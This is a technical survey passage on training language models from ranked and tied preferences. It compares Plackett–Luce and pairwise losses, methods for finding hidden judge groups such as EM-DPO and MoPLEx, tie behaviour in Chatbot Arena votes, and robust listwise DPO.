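More precise scores also do not guarantee a better policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct a problem with four responses in which the policy that always picks the highest estimated score has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the developer collects. The data includes so few comparisons of some responses that their estimated scores can be much too high. The remedy is to lower each score in proportion to its uncertainty, and they regard the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a rough version of this. The remedy applies equally to scores from pairs and from whole rankings.

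Statisticians originally used pairs to save computation. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, study several kinds of likelihood as the number of compared items grows, and describe a trade-off between precision and the amount of computation. This trade-off hardly arises in language model training when the rankings are strict and short.

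### Which pairs are safe to use

The pairwise fit recovers the right weights if the developer keeps all the pairs from complete rankings. Keeping only some of them can give wrong weights, even with unlimited data. The table shows the fitted odds of A over D in the running example (the true odds are 4 to 1) under different rules for replacing a ranking with pairs.

| Pairs that the developer keeps | Odds of A over D |
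|---|---|
| All six | 4.0 |
| The top response against each of the others | 4.0 |
| Neighboring places only | 2.2 |
| Best against worst only | 12.8 |
| All clear pairs, when the judge always ties the middle two | 4.5 |
| All clear pairs, when the judge only names the worst | 7.8 |

The neighboring-pairs rule understates the difference between A and D because A usually ranks well above D, and the rule discards the pair when it does. The best-against-worst rule overstates the difference because it keeps the pair only when one comes first and the other last, and D rarely comes first while A comes last. Developers usually apply the best-against-worst rule to rankings from a reward model, which don't vary randomly between judges, so the figure of 12.8 applies to rankings by people.

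A set of pairs is safe if it compares the response in a given place with every response below it. Suppose A and D are both still available when the judge fills that place. The judge picks A four times as often as D, whatever else is available, so the kept pairs show the right odds. The same argument holds for any combination of places, including all of them, which gives every pair.

In *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016), Khetan and Oh credit Azari Soufiani and colleagues with proving that pairwise rank-breaking of this kind is consistent, meaning it converges to the true weights. They also cite a 2014 result that no consistent rank-breaking exists for noisy-score models in general. The guarantee therefore depends on judges following Plackett–Luce, with its particular form of noise.

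The last two rows of the table concern ties. In *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016), Khetan and Oh point out that taking every available pair from a partial order, with equal weight, is common but inconsistent. Splitting a ranking with ties into pairs is an example. If the judge always picks out only the best and the worst, the clear pairs slightly exaggerate the gap between A and D, because places in the ranking, rather than the closeness of the responses, determine which pairs are tied. With only two responses under Davidson's model, dropping ties leaves the right odds.

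Khetan and Oh's remedy uses separators, items that the judge placed either above or below each of the other items. The developer keeps only the pairs that compare a separator with an item beneath it. In the running example, A is a separator, so the developer keeps its three wins. B and C are not separators, because the judge tied them, so the developer drops their wins over D.

Because that discards information, *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs* also allows comparisons between groups, up to a chosen size, though this takes more computation. With groups of two, the developer could keep the fact that B and C both rank above D by treating it as one event with probability 8/15. The marginal likelihood contains the same factor. If the list is short enough for the developer to compute this likelihood exactly, it uses all the comparisons and avoids this bias.

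### Two groups that disagree

So far, every judge has drawn rankings from the same weights. Now suppose that half the judges rank A, B, C and the other half rank C, B, A. Each item in a pair then wins half the time, just as it would if the judges ranked at random. But unlike with random ranking, only two of the six possible rankings occur, and B is never first.

A pairwise loss depends only on how often each response beats each of the others, so it is the same in both situations. Its best fit gives all three responses equal weight. Processing all the pairs from a ranking in one training step, as Ouyang and colleagues did, does not change this.

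A single Plackett–Luce model does respond to the rankings. Give A and C weight 1 and B weight $b$. Both observed rankings then have probability

$$\frac{1}{2+b} \times \frac{b}{1+b},$$

which is largest when $b^2 = 2$. The best fit therefore gives B about 1.41 times the weight of the others. It raises the probability of each observed ranking only from 0.167 to 0.172, and it gets basic facts wrong. B should come first 41 percent of the time according to this model, when in fact it never does. B should also beat A 59 percent of the time, when the judges split evenly. On pairs, the whole-ranking fit is less accurate than the pairwise one.

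The two losses would also train different policies. Under pairwise DPO, equal weights keep the probability ratios between responses the same as in the reference policy. Under listwise DPO with β = 0.1, a weight ratio of √2 multiplies the odds of writing B rather than A by 32, which favors B, the compromise that both groups rank second. The rankings don't show whether the groups would welcome this, because B could be almost as good as each group's favorite or almost as bad as its last choice.

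*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that this gap in the data is general. Nobody can learn the average reward across users from anonymous preferences. The paper also shows that DPO's policy follows the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a response one point for each response it beats. Here all three responses average one point per ranking, which matches the equal weights of the pairwise fit.

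An even split between two responses can also come from indifference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether observed disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, from judges who had no clear preference but had to choose, or from both. A tie option would help separate these cases. The two opposed groups would never use it, while judges who found the responses equally good might use it, say, half the time. If a developer then drops the ties, both cases leave the same even split.

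### Why three responses can reveal hidden groups

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) ask when a developer could work out the mix of opinions in a population without knowing who belongs to which group. They assume that each response has known features, such as relevance and style, that each person's score for it is a weighted sum of those features, and that people differ only in the weights.

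With one comparison per person, even infinitely many people are not enough to distinguish opposing opinions from no opinions. Suppose half the population gives the features some set of importances, and the other half gives them the exact opposite. For any two responses, the second half's probability of preferring the first one is 1 minus the first half's, so the average is always 0.5, however strong the opinions are. It is also 0.5 if nobody has an opinion.

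Three responses break this symmetry. Take a single feature, such as formality, and responses with values of −1, 0 and 1. Half the people have a coefficient of $b$ on this feature and half have $-b$. Both halves pick the middle response from the three with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{b} + e^{-b}}.$$

The share of people who pick the middle response is 33 percent when nobody cares about formality, 24 percent when $b = 1$ and 12 percent when $b = 2$. Every pair splits evenly in all three cases, but this share shows how strongly people disagree.

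For the general case, Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem from econometrics by Fox and colleagues (2012). Under that theorem, one choice from three options per person, rather than a full ranking, is enough to identify the whole distribution of importances, given infinitely many people, mild technical conditions and enough variation in the options.

The theorem's assumptions about features and variation are important. If each person in the earlier groups that rank A, B, C and C, B, A names only a favorite, A and C get half the votes each, and B gets none. If the scores can take any values, a single Plackett–Luce model in which B's weight is close to zero fits these votes almost perfectly. The developer would need further evidence to rule out this model, such as full rankings, in which B always comes second, or pairs, in which B wins half the time. In the theorem, the features provide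 this evidence because they connect people's choices across many sets of responses.

Pairs can also reveal groups if the developer knows which pairs come from the same person. In the two-group example, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C. Two comparisons from one person would show this, but the same comparisons from two different people would not. A ranking links all its comparisons to one person, and a developer who splits it into anonymous pairs loses that link.

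Chidambaram and colleagues use such links in a training method called EM-DPO, which trains one policy for each hidden group. It uses the current policies to estimate how likely each person is to belong to each group. It then trains every policy on everyone's choices, weighted by those estimates, and repeats both steps. Suppose there are two equally common groups. The first group's policy gives a probability of 0.8 to A over B and to B over C, and the second group's gives 0.2 to both. A person who chose A over B belongs to the first group with probability 0.8. If the same person also chose B over C, the probability rises to 0.94.

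When a person chooses the best of several responses, EM-DPO uses the first Plackett–Luce factor. A second algorithm combines the groups' policies into one for users whose group is unknown, limiting the worst loss any group suffers compared with having its own policy. In the reported experiments, training on choices among three responses worked better than training on pairs.

### MoPLEx

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, extend this approach from single choices to full rankings. Their model assumes that each ranking comes from one of $k$ groups, and that each group has a Plackett–Luce model of its own. The probability of a ranking $\sigma$ is a weighted average over the groups,

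$$P(\sigma) = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \alpha_c\, P_c(\sigma),$$

where $\alpha_c$ is the share of group $c$. The scores of each group are DPO's log ratios, computed with a separate adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to the language model. The algorithm alternates between assigning rankings to groups and training the adapters, much as EM-DPO does.

Short rankings limit how many groups the model can separate. In a result adapted from *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016), if judges fall into $k$ groups and each ranking covers at most $2k-1$ responses, some pairs of different mixtures give every ranking the same probability. For example, one set of judges might be split evenly between the rankings A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C, and another between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Both sets would rank any three of the responses in the same ways and equally often, so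 only rankings of all four tell them apart.

The result shows that, with two groups, rankings of a single set of three responses do not always identify the mixture. This is consistent with the theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues use, because that theorem assumes linear scores and varied sets of responses. Some mixtures can still be identified from a single set of three. If half the judges always rank A, B, C and half always rank C, B, A, only one mixture of two Plackett–Luce models fits. No single Plackett–Luce model can produce just those two rankings, so each group must have one of them.

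In a synthetic test with three or four groups, a small Qwen model trained on pairs assigned judges to groups little better than chance. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 100,000 pairs did not solve the problem. The model did much better when trained on longer rankings.

Real datasets rarely contain rankings long enough to identify many groups, so Dongyue Li and colleagues lengthen them. The untrained model writes extra responses, and the algorithm places them below the responses the judge ranked, without ordering them among themselves. A model trained on UltraFeedback's criteria scored 81 percent of the extra responses below the existing ones. They prove that lengthened rankings can identify $k$ groups if there are at least $k$ extra responses with distinct scores.

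The proof covers data in which any response, including an extra one, can reach the top places. In the training data, the extra responses are always at the bottom, whichever group the judge belongs to, so their position adds no information about the groups. They could still help as additional examples of worse responses.

Computing scores for so many responses under every adapter is expensive. The algorithm therefore computes exact scores for only a few anchor responses. For the others, it uses the anchor's score and its gradient with respect to the input embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model:

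$$r(x,y) \approx r(x,y_0) + \nabla_h r(x,y_0) \cdot \left[h(x,y) - h(x,y_0)\right],$$

where $y_0$ is an anchor and $h$ is the embedding. The paper reports errors of less than 5 percent on UltraFeedback for models with up to 34 billion parameters. However, this is the average squared relative error, and a squared error of 5 percent corresponds to an ordinary error of about 22 percent of the score. The approximation hardly affected the results: exact computation gave a ranking accuracy of 75.6 percent, compared with 75.0. With two anchors, it also halved the training time and cut memory use to a third.

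The main experiments trained Qwen3-0.6B on two datasets. In UltraFeedback, the four groups are grading criteria (helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness), and the researchers kept only prompts where the criteria gave different rankings. Persona contains pairwise choices from 12 user profiles that differ in age, sex and race. Clustering accuracy is the share of test rankings that the method assigned to the right group, and ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that it put in the right order. All figures are percentages, and dashes mark methods that do not form groups.

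| Method | UltraFeedback, clustering | UltraFeedback, ranking | Persona, clustering | Persona, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 58.2 | – | 57.7 |
| LiPO | – | 63.3 | – | 57.1 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2 | 60.6 | 18.4 | 49.8 |
| EM-DPO | 26.9 | 59.3 | 18.3 | 49.6 |
| MoPLEx | 70.9 | 75.0 | 57.1 | 76.4 |

MaxMin-RLHF also fits a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. On UltraFeedback, both earlier mixtures assigned rankings to the correct criteria barely more often than chance, which is 25 percent for four groups.

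MoPLEx assigned 57 percent of the choices in Persona to the correct profile, a result that longer rankings don't explain. A choice between two responses has only two outcomes, so if the prompts and responses gave no clue about the profile, and all 12 profiles were equally common, no method could assign more than 2 in 12 choices correctly, or 17 percent. The earlier mixtures are close to that limit. To exceed it by so much, MoPLEx must have found clues to the profile in the prompts and responses.

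An ablation on UltraFeedback, in which the researchers removed one part of the method at a time, gives the best evidence about what whole rankings contribute:

| Version | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 75.0 |
| Pairs instead of Plackett–Luce | 71.6 |
| No extra responses | 70.7 |
| One group instead of four | 65.5 |

Modelling several groups contributes most to MoPLEx's score, at 9.5 points. Replacing Plackett–Luce with pairs lowers the score by 3.4 points, about one and a half standard errors with three training runs per version. The version with pairs still scores 12 points higher than EM-DPO, which also fits a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, so most of MoPLEx's lead over EM-DPO does not come from the Plackett–Luce formula. If the algorithm kept the pairs from one ranking together when it assigned groups, the version with pairs also preserved the link between one judge's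 comparisons.

### The same rankings with two losses

A robotics study, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026), isolates the choice of loss more cleanly than most language model experiments. It trains a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that accepts images as input, ranked sets of three, four or five images by how close the robot was to finishing the task. One version of the reward model was trained on the Plackett–Luce probability of each ranking, and the other on all the pairs from rankings of the same size, collected in the same way. The two versions did not see identical data, because each robot gathered its own images as it learned.

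The table shows how often the trained robot succeeded, in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Images ranked | Drawer, Plackett–Luce | Drawer, pairs | Door, Plackett–Luce | Door, pairs | Button, Plackett–Luce | Button, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74 | 83 | 40 | 44 | 22 | 36 |
| 4 | 86 | 84 | 48 | 52 | 41 | 45 |
| 5 | 81 | 89 | 54 | 47 | 26 | 7 |

Pairs did better than Plackett–Luce in six of the nine comparisons and averaged 54 percent, compared with 52. Katkuri and colleagues highlight the button task with five images, where Plackett–Luce won by 19 points with a p-value of 0.045, but that rises to 0.405 after correction for the nine comparisons. Standard errors were as high as 22 points, so the study could not have detected the small gain in precision that the theory predicts.

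A third version asked the image model to compare only two images per request. With the same number of requests, it succeeded 89, 39 and 38 percent of the time on the three tasks, an average of 55 percent. A ranking of five images implies ten pairs, yet the additional comparisons brought no visible benefit. The amount of preference data probably did not limit these robots. With the correct reward from the simulator, robots trained by the same procedure closed the door every time.

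### Choosing what to have ranked

With equal weights, a ranking of nine responses is worth 12.3 separate comparisons. The judge reads only nine responses to rank them, rather than about 25 for the comparisons, but makes more decisions. Sorting nine responses takes at least 18.5 pairwise decisions on average, because each decision can at best halve the number of possible orders. Rankings therefore save effort when responses are long, but pairs are the better choice when responses are short and hard to tell apart. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also cite advice to ask people about no more than seven options at once.

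Picking only the best response takes less work than ranking them all, but gives less information. With three equally good responses, picking the best is worth 1.33 pairwise comparisons, while a full ranking is worth 2.33 and requires no extra reading. A judge who read the same number of responses in pairs would make 1.5 comparisons, so picking the best of three is slightly worse than comparing pairs for estimating a single set of weights. However, it can help identify groups that anonymous pairs cannot.

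The choice of responses also matters, because a comparison provides less information when its outcome is easier to predict. Comparing responses with weights of 4 and 1 provides 64 percent as much information as comparing two equals, and with weights of 100 and 1 the figure is 4 percent. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao suggest asking about the pair whose difference in features the earlier comparisons covered least. Other methods choose comparisons on which several reward models disagree.

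Lee, Yi and Oh, whom Katkuri and colleagues cite, analyzed how to choose which sets of items to rank. They showed that, in theory, longer rankings make learning more efficient when the learner selects suitably informative sets, which earlier analyses had failed to establish. In their work, however, splitting the chosen rankings into pairs was faster and gave better results in practice than using the Plackett–Luce loss. Katkuri and colleagues picked their images at random, so their results do not test this kind of selection.

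Responses that help estimate one set of weights shared by all judges may not reveal disagreement between groups. If both groups rank A above B above C, having more people rank those three will not separate them. A developer looking for hidden groups needs responses that the groups order differently, including some that one group's favorite beats and the other group's favorite does not. Recording which judge made each comparison is an easier first step, since it preserves the links between a person's answers without adding labeling time.

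## What do people mean by a tie, and how reliable are their rankings?

A tie may mean that the judge finds two responses equally good, cannot tell which is better, or cannot compare them, and each meaning calls for a different loss. Public votes give some evidence about which meaning people intend. The largest collection comes from Chatbot Arena, where a visitor writes a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models, and presses one of four buttons: the first is better, the second is better, tie, or both are bad.

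### How often people declare ties

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters chose "tie" 18.7 percent of the time and "both are bad" 17.0 percent, so counting both as ties roughly doubles the tie rate. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports 20.4 percent ties among 1.37 million Arena votes, which suggests that its data leaves out "both are bad".

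People who compare written arguments declare ties about as often as Arena voters press "tie". *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses 13,952 such comparisons, in which people declared ties 14 percent of the time when judging logic and 18 percent when judging rhetoric. Tie rates varied far more among language models that judged the same arguments. Mistral-7B, a small model, declared ties in up to 92 percent of comparisons with one style of prompt, while larger models declared fewer.

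Some datasets contain unlabeled ties. Guo and colleagues found that 12.1 percent of the pairs in a popular two-response version of UltraFeedback had equal GPT-4 scores, although the dataset names a winner for every pair. In one such pair, both responses correctly describe the dancer Ninette de Valois and score 8.5.

### Two bad answers are not a tie

Chen, Zheng and Zhu model a voter who rejects both answers when neither reaches a threshold of quality. Unlike a tie, which depends on the gap between the two answers, a rejection depends on how good the better one is. DPO's scores have no such threshold, because only differences between responses to the same prompt affect the loss. If a developer records "both are bad" as a tie, a loss such as DPO-D will pull the two scores together, even if the voter thought one answer was much worse. Leaving such a pair unordered is safer.

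The shares of "tie" and "both are bad" votes also changed differently over time. In the 1.26 million votes where both models were fixed versions, the share of "both are bad" votes within the same pair of models rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. For fourteen pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the "both are bad" share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. Chen, Zheng and Zhu also found the rise when they compared each voter's votes over time, although they identified voters by network address, which several people can share.

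Adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts hardly reduced the trend. The data doesn't include the prompts' text, so they may still have become harder in ways these labels miss. More likely, people came to expect more as they got used to better models. Their comparisons were steadier, with the stronger model winning about two thirds of the clear votes and no trend during 2024. A developer who combines several years of votes can therefore trust the comparisons more than the rejections.

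### Do draws mean that two models are equal?

Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two models are equally strong. In Elo, the system used in chess, a draw counts as half a win for each side. A model rated 100 points above its opponent should score 0.64 on average, so a draw lowers its rating and raises its opponent's.

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) tests this practice on three arena datasets with four rating systems. Each system ran once with the usual updates and once without updating ratings after draws. Skipping the updates after draws improved all four systems' predictions of battle outcomes, including draws, by 1 to 3 percent in relative terms. For a system that predicts half the outcomes correctly, that means about one more correct prediction per hundred battles.

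Draws also depended on the query. They were 1.37 times as likely for queries rated very easy, and 1.35 times as likely for highly objective ones. The paper's explanation is that both models tend to succeed on an easy query, so a draw gives more information about the query than about the models.

The study counts every battle without a winner as a draw. If these include "both are bad" votes, its figures may understate how strongly easy prompts lead to real ties. In Chen, Zheng and Zhu's data, voters rejected both answers in 14.7 percent of votes on easy, single-turn English prompts, compared with 17.2 percent on English prompts overall. If easy prompts produce more draws but fewer of these rejections, real ties must increase by more than draws do.

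These results are a reason not to move two models' ratings closer together after a draw, but they are a weaker objection to DPO-RK and DPO-D, which score individual responses. If two models name the capital of France correctly, their responses are equally good even if one model is much better overall.

The results cast doubt on using the same tie parameter $\nu$ for every prompt. A developer could use a larger $\nu$ for easy prompts, where ties are common, so that each tie has less influence. The unknown constant $Z(x)$ would still cancel. For example, when the policy gives B a weight of 3 and C a weight of 4/3, raising $\nu$ from 2 to 4 in DPO-D reduces the push on each response from 0.10 to 0.07.

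### Fitting tie models to the votes

Ameli and colleagues fitted the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models to votes on 129 language models, which formed 3,455 pairs. With one tie parameter for all pairs, the errors on ties exceeded 10 percent. They therefore gave each pair its own parameter, built from contributions by the two models:

$$\log \nu_{ij} = g_i \cdot \phi_j + g_j \cdot \phi_i.$$

Here $g_i$ is a list of numbers learned for model $i$, and $\phi_i$ is a fixed list of the same length. This lets some models tie more often than expected from their strength. It reduced the error on ties by a factor of about 100.

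That error measures how well the formula fits the votes used to estimate it, and the version with 20 numbers per model has 2,709 parameters for 3,455 pairs, so a close fit is unsurprising. Predictions for individual votes hardly improved. The typical probability that the Rao–Kupper model gave to the actual vote rose from 36.4 to 36.6 percent.

In the same results, the score gap barely helps predict ties. Predicting a 20.4 percent chance of a tie in every battle would give an average loss of about 0.324 from the tied votes. The ordinary Rao–Kupper model, which uses the gap, lowers this only to 0.323, and the 20 extra numbers per model lower it to 0.319. This fits the argument in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that a draw does not show that two models are equal.

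Rao–Kupper fits slightly better than Davidson. Its log-likelihood is only 0.0005 higher per vote, but over 1.37 million votes this adds up to nearly 700, too large to be chance if the votes are independent. The choice matters little for ranking the models. The top models kept their places under all the methods that Ameli and colleagues compared in detail.

The link between ties and equal strength is clearer in averages over many votes. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) studied Arena model pairs with at least 200 clear votes each. The median tie rate was 11.4 percent overall and 21.1 percent for pairs in which neither model won more than 60 percent of the clear votes. Across pairs, the correlation between the tie rate and the winning margin was −0.575. This is compatible with the weak predictions for single votes, because about four in five votes between closely matched models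 are still not ties.

### How consistently people order responses

If a share $p$ of people prefer one response, two people who each pick a winner agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. An 82 to 18 split gives 70 percent agreement, while a 60 to 40 split gives only 52 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected from coin flips. For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed about 73 percent of the time.

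Close splits are common. Lee found that votes on 17.6 percent of the well-sampled Arena pairs split 60 to 40 or closer. Almost every vote on such a pair concerns a different prompt, so the split reflects variation between prompts as well as disagreement between people. Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between generated images, has repeated votes on the same prompt and pair of image models. Of its 5,016 comparisons with repeated votes, 14.2 percent were that close, although some had only ten votes, so their splits are rough estimates. On BigCodeArena, 41 percent of 66 model pairs were that close, even though voters could run the programs they compared.

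The closer a pair is, the more votes it takes to establish a preference. Among Arena pairs with at least 200 votes, the margin after 50 votes had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the final margin. But every pair that was within 60 to 40 after 50 votes was still unresolved after 200. Detecting a preference with 90 percent reliability takes about $2.63/(p - 0.5)^2$ clear votes, where $p$ is the fraction of clear votes for one side. That is 26 votes for a split of 82 to 18 and about 730 for a split of 56 to 44.

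Lee therefore warns against treating an inconclusive comparison as proof of equality. If a developer calls two responses tied because a few votes split evenly, a loss that does not favor either order fits the evidence better than one that rewards equal scores. If a single judge had to choose between two nearly equal responses, the recorded order is close to random.

Low agreement on complete rankings doesn't show that people become less careful as lists grow. Two judges would rarely produce the same complete ranking even under the Plackett–Luce model, which assumes that people are just as careful with longer lists, since each pair has the same odds in a list of any length. With weights 4, 2, 2 and 1, for example, two judges would agree on 57 percent of pairs but rank all four responses identically only 6.6 percent of the time.

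A researcher could test for a real decline in reliability by asking people to compare the same two responses alone and within a longer list. The Arena, argument and image data can't be used for this test because people saw only two items at a time. The closest evidence is indirect. Tang and Feng suspected noise in the lower places of their rankings, but a reward model had produced those rankings.

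### Training as if the ranking may be wrong

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, build this unreliability into the loss. They assume that the recorded ranking $\sigma^*$ may be wrong and let an imaginary adversary move a share $\rho$ of the probability from it to other rankings of the same responses. The adversary does the most damage by putting the whole share on the ranking with the highest Plackett–Luce loss. If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the ordinary listwise loss for ranking $\sigma$, the robust loss is

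$$\ell(\sigma^*) + \rho \left[\max_{\sigma} \ell(\sigma) - \ell(\sigma^*)\right].$$

The worst ranking always lists the responses from the lowest score to the highest. The listwise loss is minus the sum of all the scores, plus the logarithm of the total remaining weight at each choice. The sum of the scores is the same for every order, so only the remaining weight depends on the order. It is largest at every choice when the judge picks the lowest-scoring, and therefore lightest, responses first. So a program can find the worst ranking by sorting the scores instead of checking all $K!$ rankings.

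In the running example, the recorded order A, B, C, D has a loss of 2.13, and the worst order, D, B, C, A, has a loss of 4.68. With $\rho = 0.05$, the robust loss is 2.26. The upward push on A falls from 0.56 to 0.45, and the downward push on D from 0.64 to 0.57.

With two responses, the correction is zero while the policy disagrees with the label. Once the policy agrees, the loss equals that of label smoothing, which treats each label as wrong with probability $\rho$. This loss is lowest when the policy gives the recorded winner a $1 - \rho$ probability of winning, so the scores stop moving apart at that point.

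The correction does little about an arbitrary tie-break. With $\rho = 0.05$, training on A, B, C, D still pushes B up by 0.39 and C down by 0.26, almost the same as without the correction. A judge who misorders close responses usually swaps neighbors, but the adversary reverses the whole list. The correction therefore holds back all the scores, not only those in the doubtful comparison.

Wu and colleagues corrupted some of the training rankings in UltraFeedback, with four responses per prompt, to test the method. A near-tie error swaps the two neighbors with the closest scores, and a top-rank error moves a lower response into first place. The table shows how well the trained models' scores matched clean rankings, measured by Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The robust loss uses $\rho = 0.05$.

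| Errors in the training rankings | Listwise, Qwen3-0.6B | Robust, Qwen3-0.6B | Listwise, Qwen3-8B | Robust, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Near-tie, 40% of rankings | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.348 | 0.356 |
| Near-tie, all rankings | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Top-rank, 40% of rankings | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Top-rank, all rankings | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

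The robust loss helped in every row with added errors and hurt slightly without them. Its clear gains came when every ranking had a false winner, which is unlikely in real data. Doubling $\rho$ to 0.10 made the method worse than ordinary listwise training in seven of the eight corrupted cases, so a developer has to choose $\rho$ carefully. In the near-tie rows, reversing the closest neighbors in every ranking lowered the correlation by only 11 to 15 percent, so mistakes between nearly equal responses did limited harm.

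In a second experiment, the policy generated two or four responses to each prompt during training, and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's responses with the preferred ones in the dataset. Without the correction, going from two responses to four lowered the 8B model's win rate from 25.0 to 23.8 percent. With $\rho = 0.05$, the win rates were 27.7 percent for two responses and 28.9 percent for four.

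Most of that improvement came from the correction, since the longer list added only 1.2 points. The published percentages are consistent with about 256 test prompts, which would give each win rate a standard error of almost 3 points. All the rankings in both experiments came from models, and Wu and colleagues added the errors in the first experiment artificially. Whether the correction helps with mistakes that people make remains untested.

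## Do trained models reproduce graded preferences and ties?

In most of the experiments described so far, two models answered the same prompts and a judge picked the better answer. A higher win rate suggests that a model writes better responses, but it does not show whether the model has learned that response A is much better than D and slightly better than B, and that B and C are tied. Testing this requires having the model score responses that people have already ranked, then comparing its scores with their rankings.

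### Four measures

Ranking accuracy is the share of clear pairs in which the model puts the judge's winner first. It excludes ties and does not depend on how far apart the scores are.

Rank correlation compares whole rankings. Kendall's tau-b, a version that allows ties, is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{N_{\text{judge}}\, N_{\text{model}}}},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that judge and model put in the same order, $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders, and the two $N$s count the pairs that each did not tie. A model's scores are almost never exactly equal, so a model that gets all five clear pairs in the running example right reaches only $5/\sqrt{5 \times 6}$, or 0.91. It gets the same 0.91 whether B and C are a hair apart or far apart.

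If a model's scores are calibrated, judges should prefer a response in about 70 percent of the comparisons where the scores imply a 70 percent chance that it wins. With a tie model such as Davidson's, a researcher can check the predicted share of ties in the same way.

The last measure is the spread of scores among equally good answers. It has to be interpreted together with the score gaps between unequal answers, because an untrained policy gives every response a DPO score of 0 and so has no spread.

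Suppose many judges compare the four responses, and their choices match weights of 4, 2, 2 and 1. One model gives the responses weights of 4, 2.05, 1.95 and 1, and another gives them 4, 3.9, 1.1 and 1. The table shows how often the first response in each pair wins, in percent.

| Comparison | Judges | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 67 | 66 | 51 |
| A beats C | 67 | 67 | 78 |
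| A beats D | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B beats D | 67 | 67 | 80 |
| C beats D | 67 | 66 | 52 |
| B beats C | 50 | 51 | 78 |

Both models have a ranking accuracy of 100 percent and a tau-b of 0.91, and both score A highest of the four. But only the first is well calibrated. The gap between its scores for B and C is 4 percent of the gap between A and D, compared with 91 percent in the second model.

### A test of ranking accuracy in 2024

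Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, took pairs of responses from public preference datasets and checked which one each of 14 open models was more likely to write. They used the policy's probability rather than DPO's score, which compares the policy with the reference, because people sample from the policy. The two measures can disagree. If the reference policy is 1,000 times as likely to write the loser as the winner, and training improves the winner's odds by a factor of 100, DPO's score favors the winner while the policy still favors the loser by 10 to 1.

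These are some of the accuracies, in percent, of two models before and after DPO. AlpacaFarm has votes from four people on each pair, and Anthropic HH is the assistant dataset described earlier. The "per token" columns correct for length by averaging the log-probability over the tokens.

| Model | AlpacaFarm | AlpacaFarm, per token | Anthropic HH | Anthropic HH, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, before DPO | 41.5 | 54.5 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
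| Zephyr 7B, after DPO | 42.1 | 54.3 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Tulu 2 7B, before DPO | 41.9 | 53.2 | 46.7 | 51.8 |
| Tulu 2 7B, after DPO | 42.1 | 53.4 | 46.1 | 51.4 |

Guessing would give 50 percent. The uncorrected figures fall below that mainly because longer texts have lower probabilities and people tend to prefer longer responses. Comparing the rows is more informative, and it shows that DPO changed the figures almost not at all.

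UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, and a model counted as correct only if it reproduced their whole order. Guessing would succeed 4.2 percent of the time. The 14 models succeeded 1.2 to 1.8 percent of the time, or 2.1 to 3.5 percent when scored per token. This measure is harsh, since swapping two adjacent, nearly equal responses counts as a complete failure.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues also used the formula for the ideal DPO policy to calculate how well perfect training would do. At β = 0.1, an 80 to 20 preference multiplies the winner's odds by about a million ($4^{10}$), which is enough to overturn most mistakes in the reference policy. A 60 to 40 preference multiplies them by only 58, so even perfect training would leave many slight preferences in the wrong order. For the models they tested, the median ideal accuracy over a range of β values was between 73 and 99 percent, 19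 to 59 points above what the models achieved.

### Why DPO rarely reverses an order

The explanation is in the DPO loss. Let $c$ be the log of the reference policy's odds in favor of the loser. The trained policy ranks the pair correctly only if

$$\text{loss} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c).$$

The loss starts at 0.69. With β = 0.1, it has to fall to 0.31 before the order changes if $c = 10$, and to 0.007 if $c = 50$. At 0.007, the gradient on each response's log-probability is less than a hundredth of its maximum. Long responses often have large values of $c$ because small differences per token add up. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that the hardest pairs were much longer than the easy ones.

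One study trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic HH. In the Pythia run it describes in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the wrongly ordered training pairs by the time the validation loss was lowest. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the gap on pairs the model already ordered correctly.

They also compared ranking accuracy with win rates, which GPT-4 judged on 500 prompts. Both rose early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy and the loss on test data kept improving. A model can evidently get better at ranking responses it is given while getting worse at writing its own. The researchers do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

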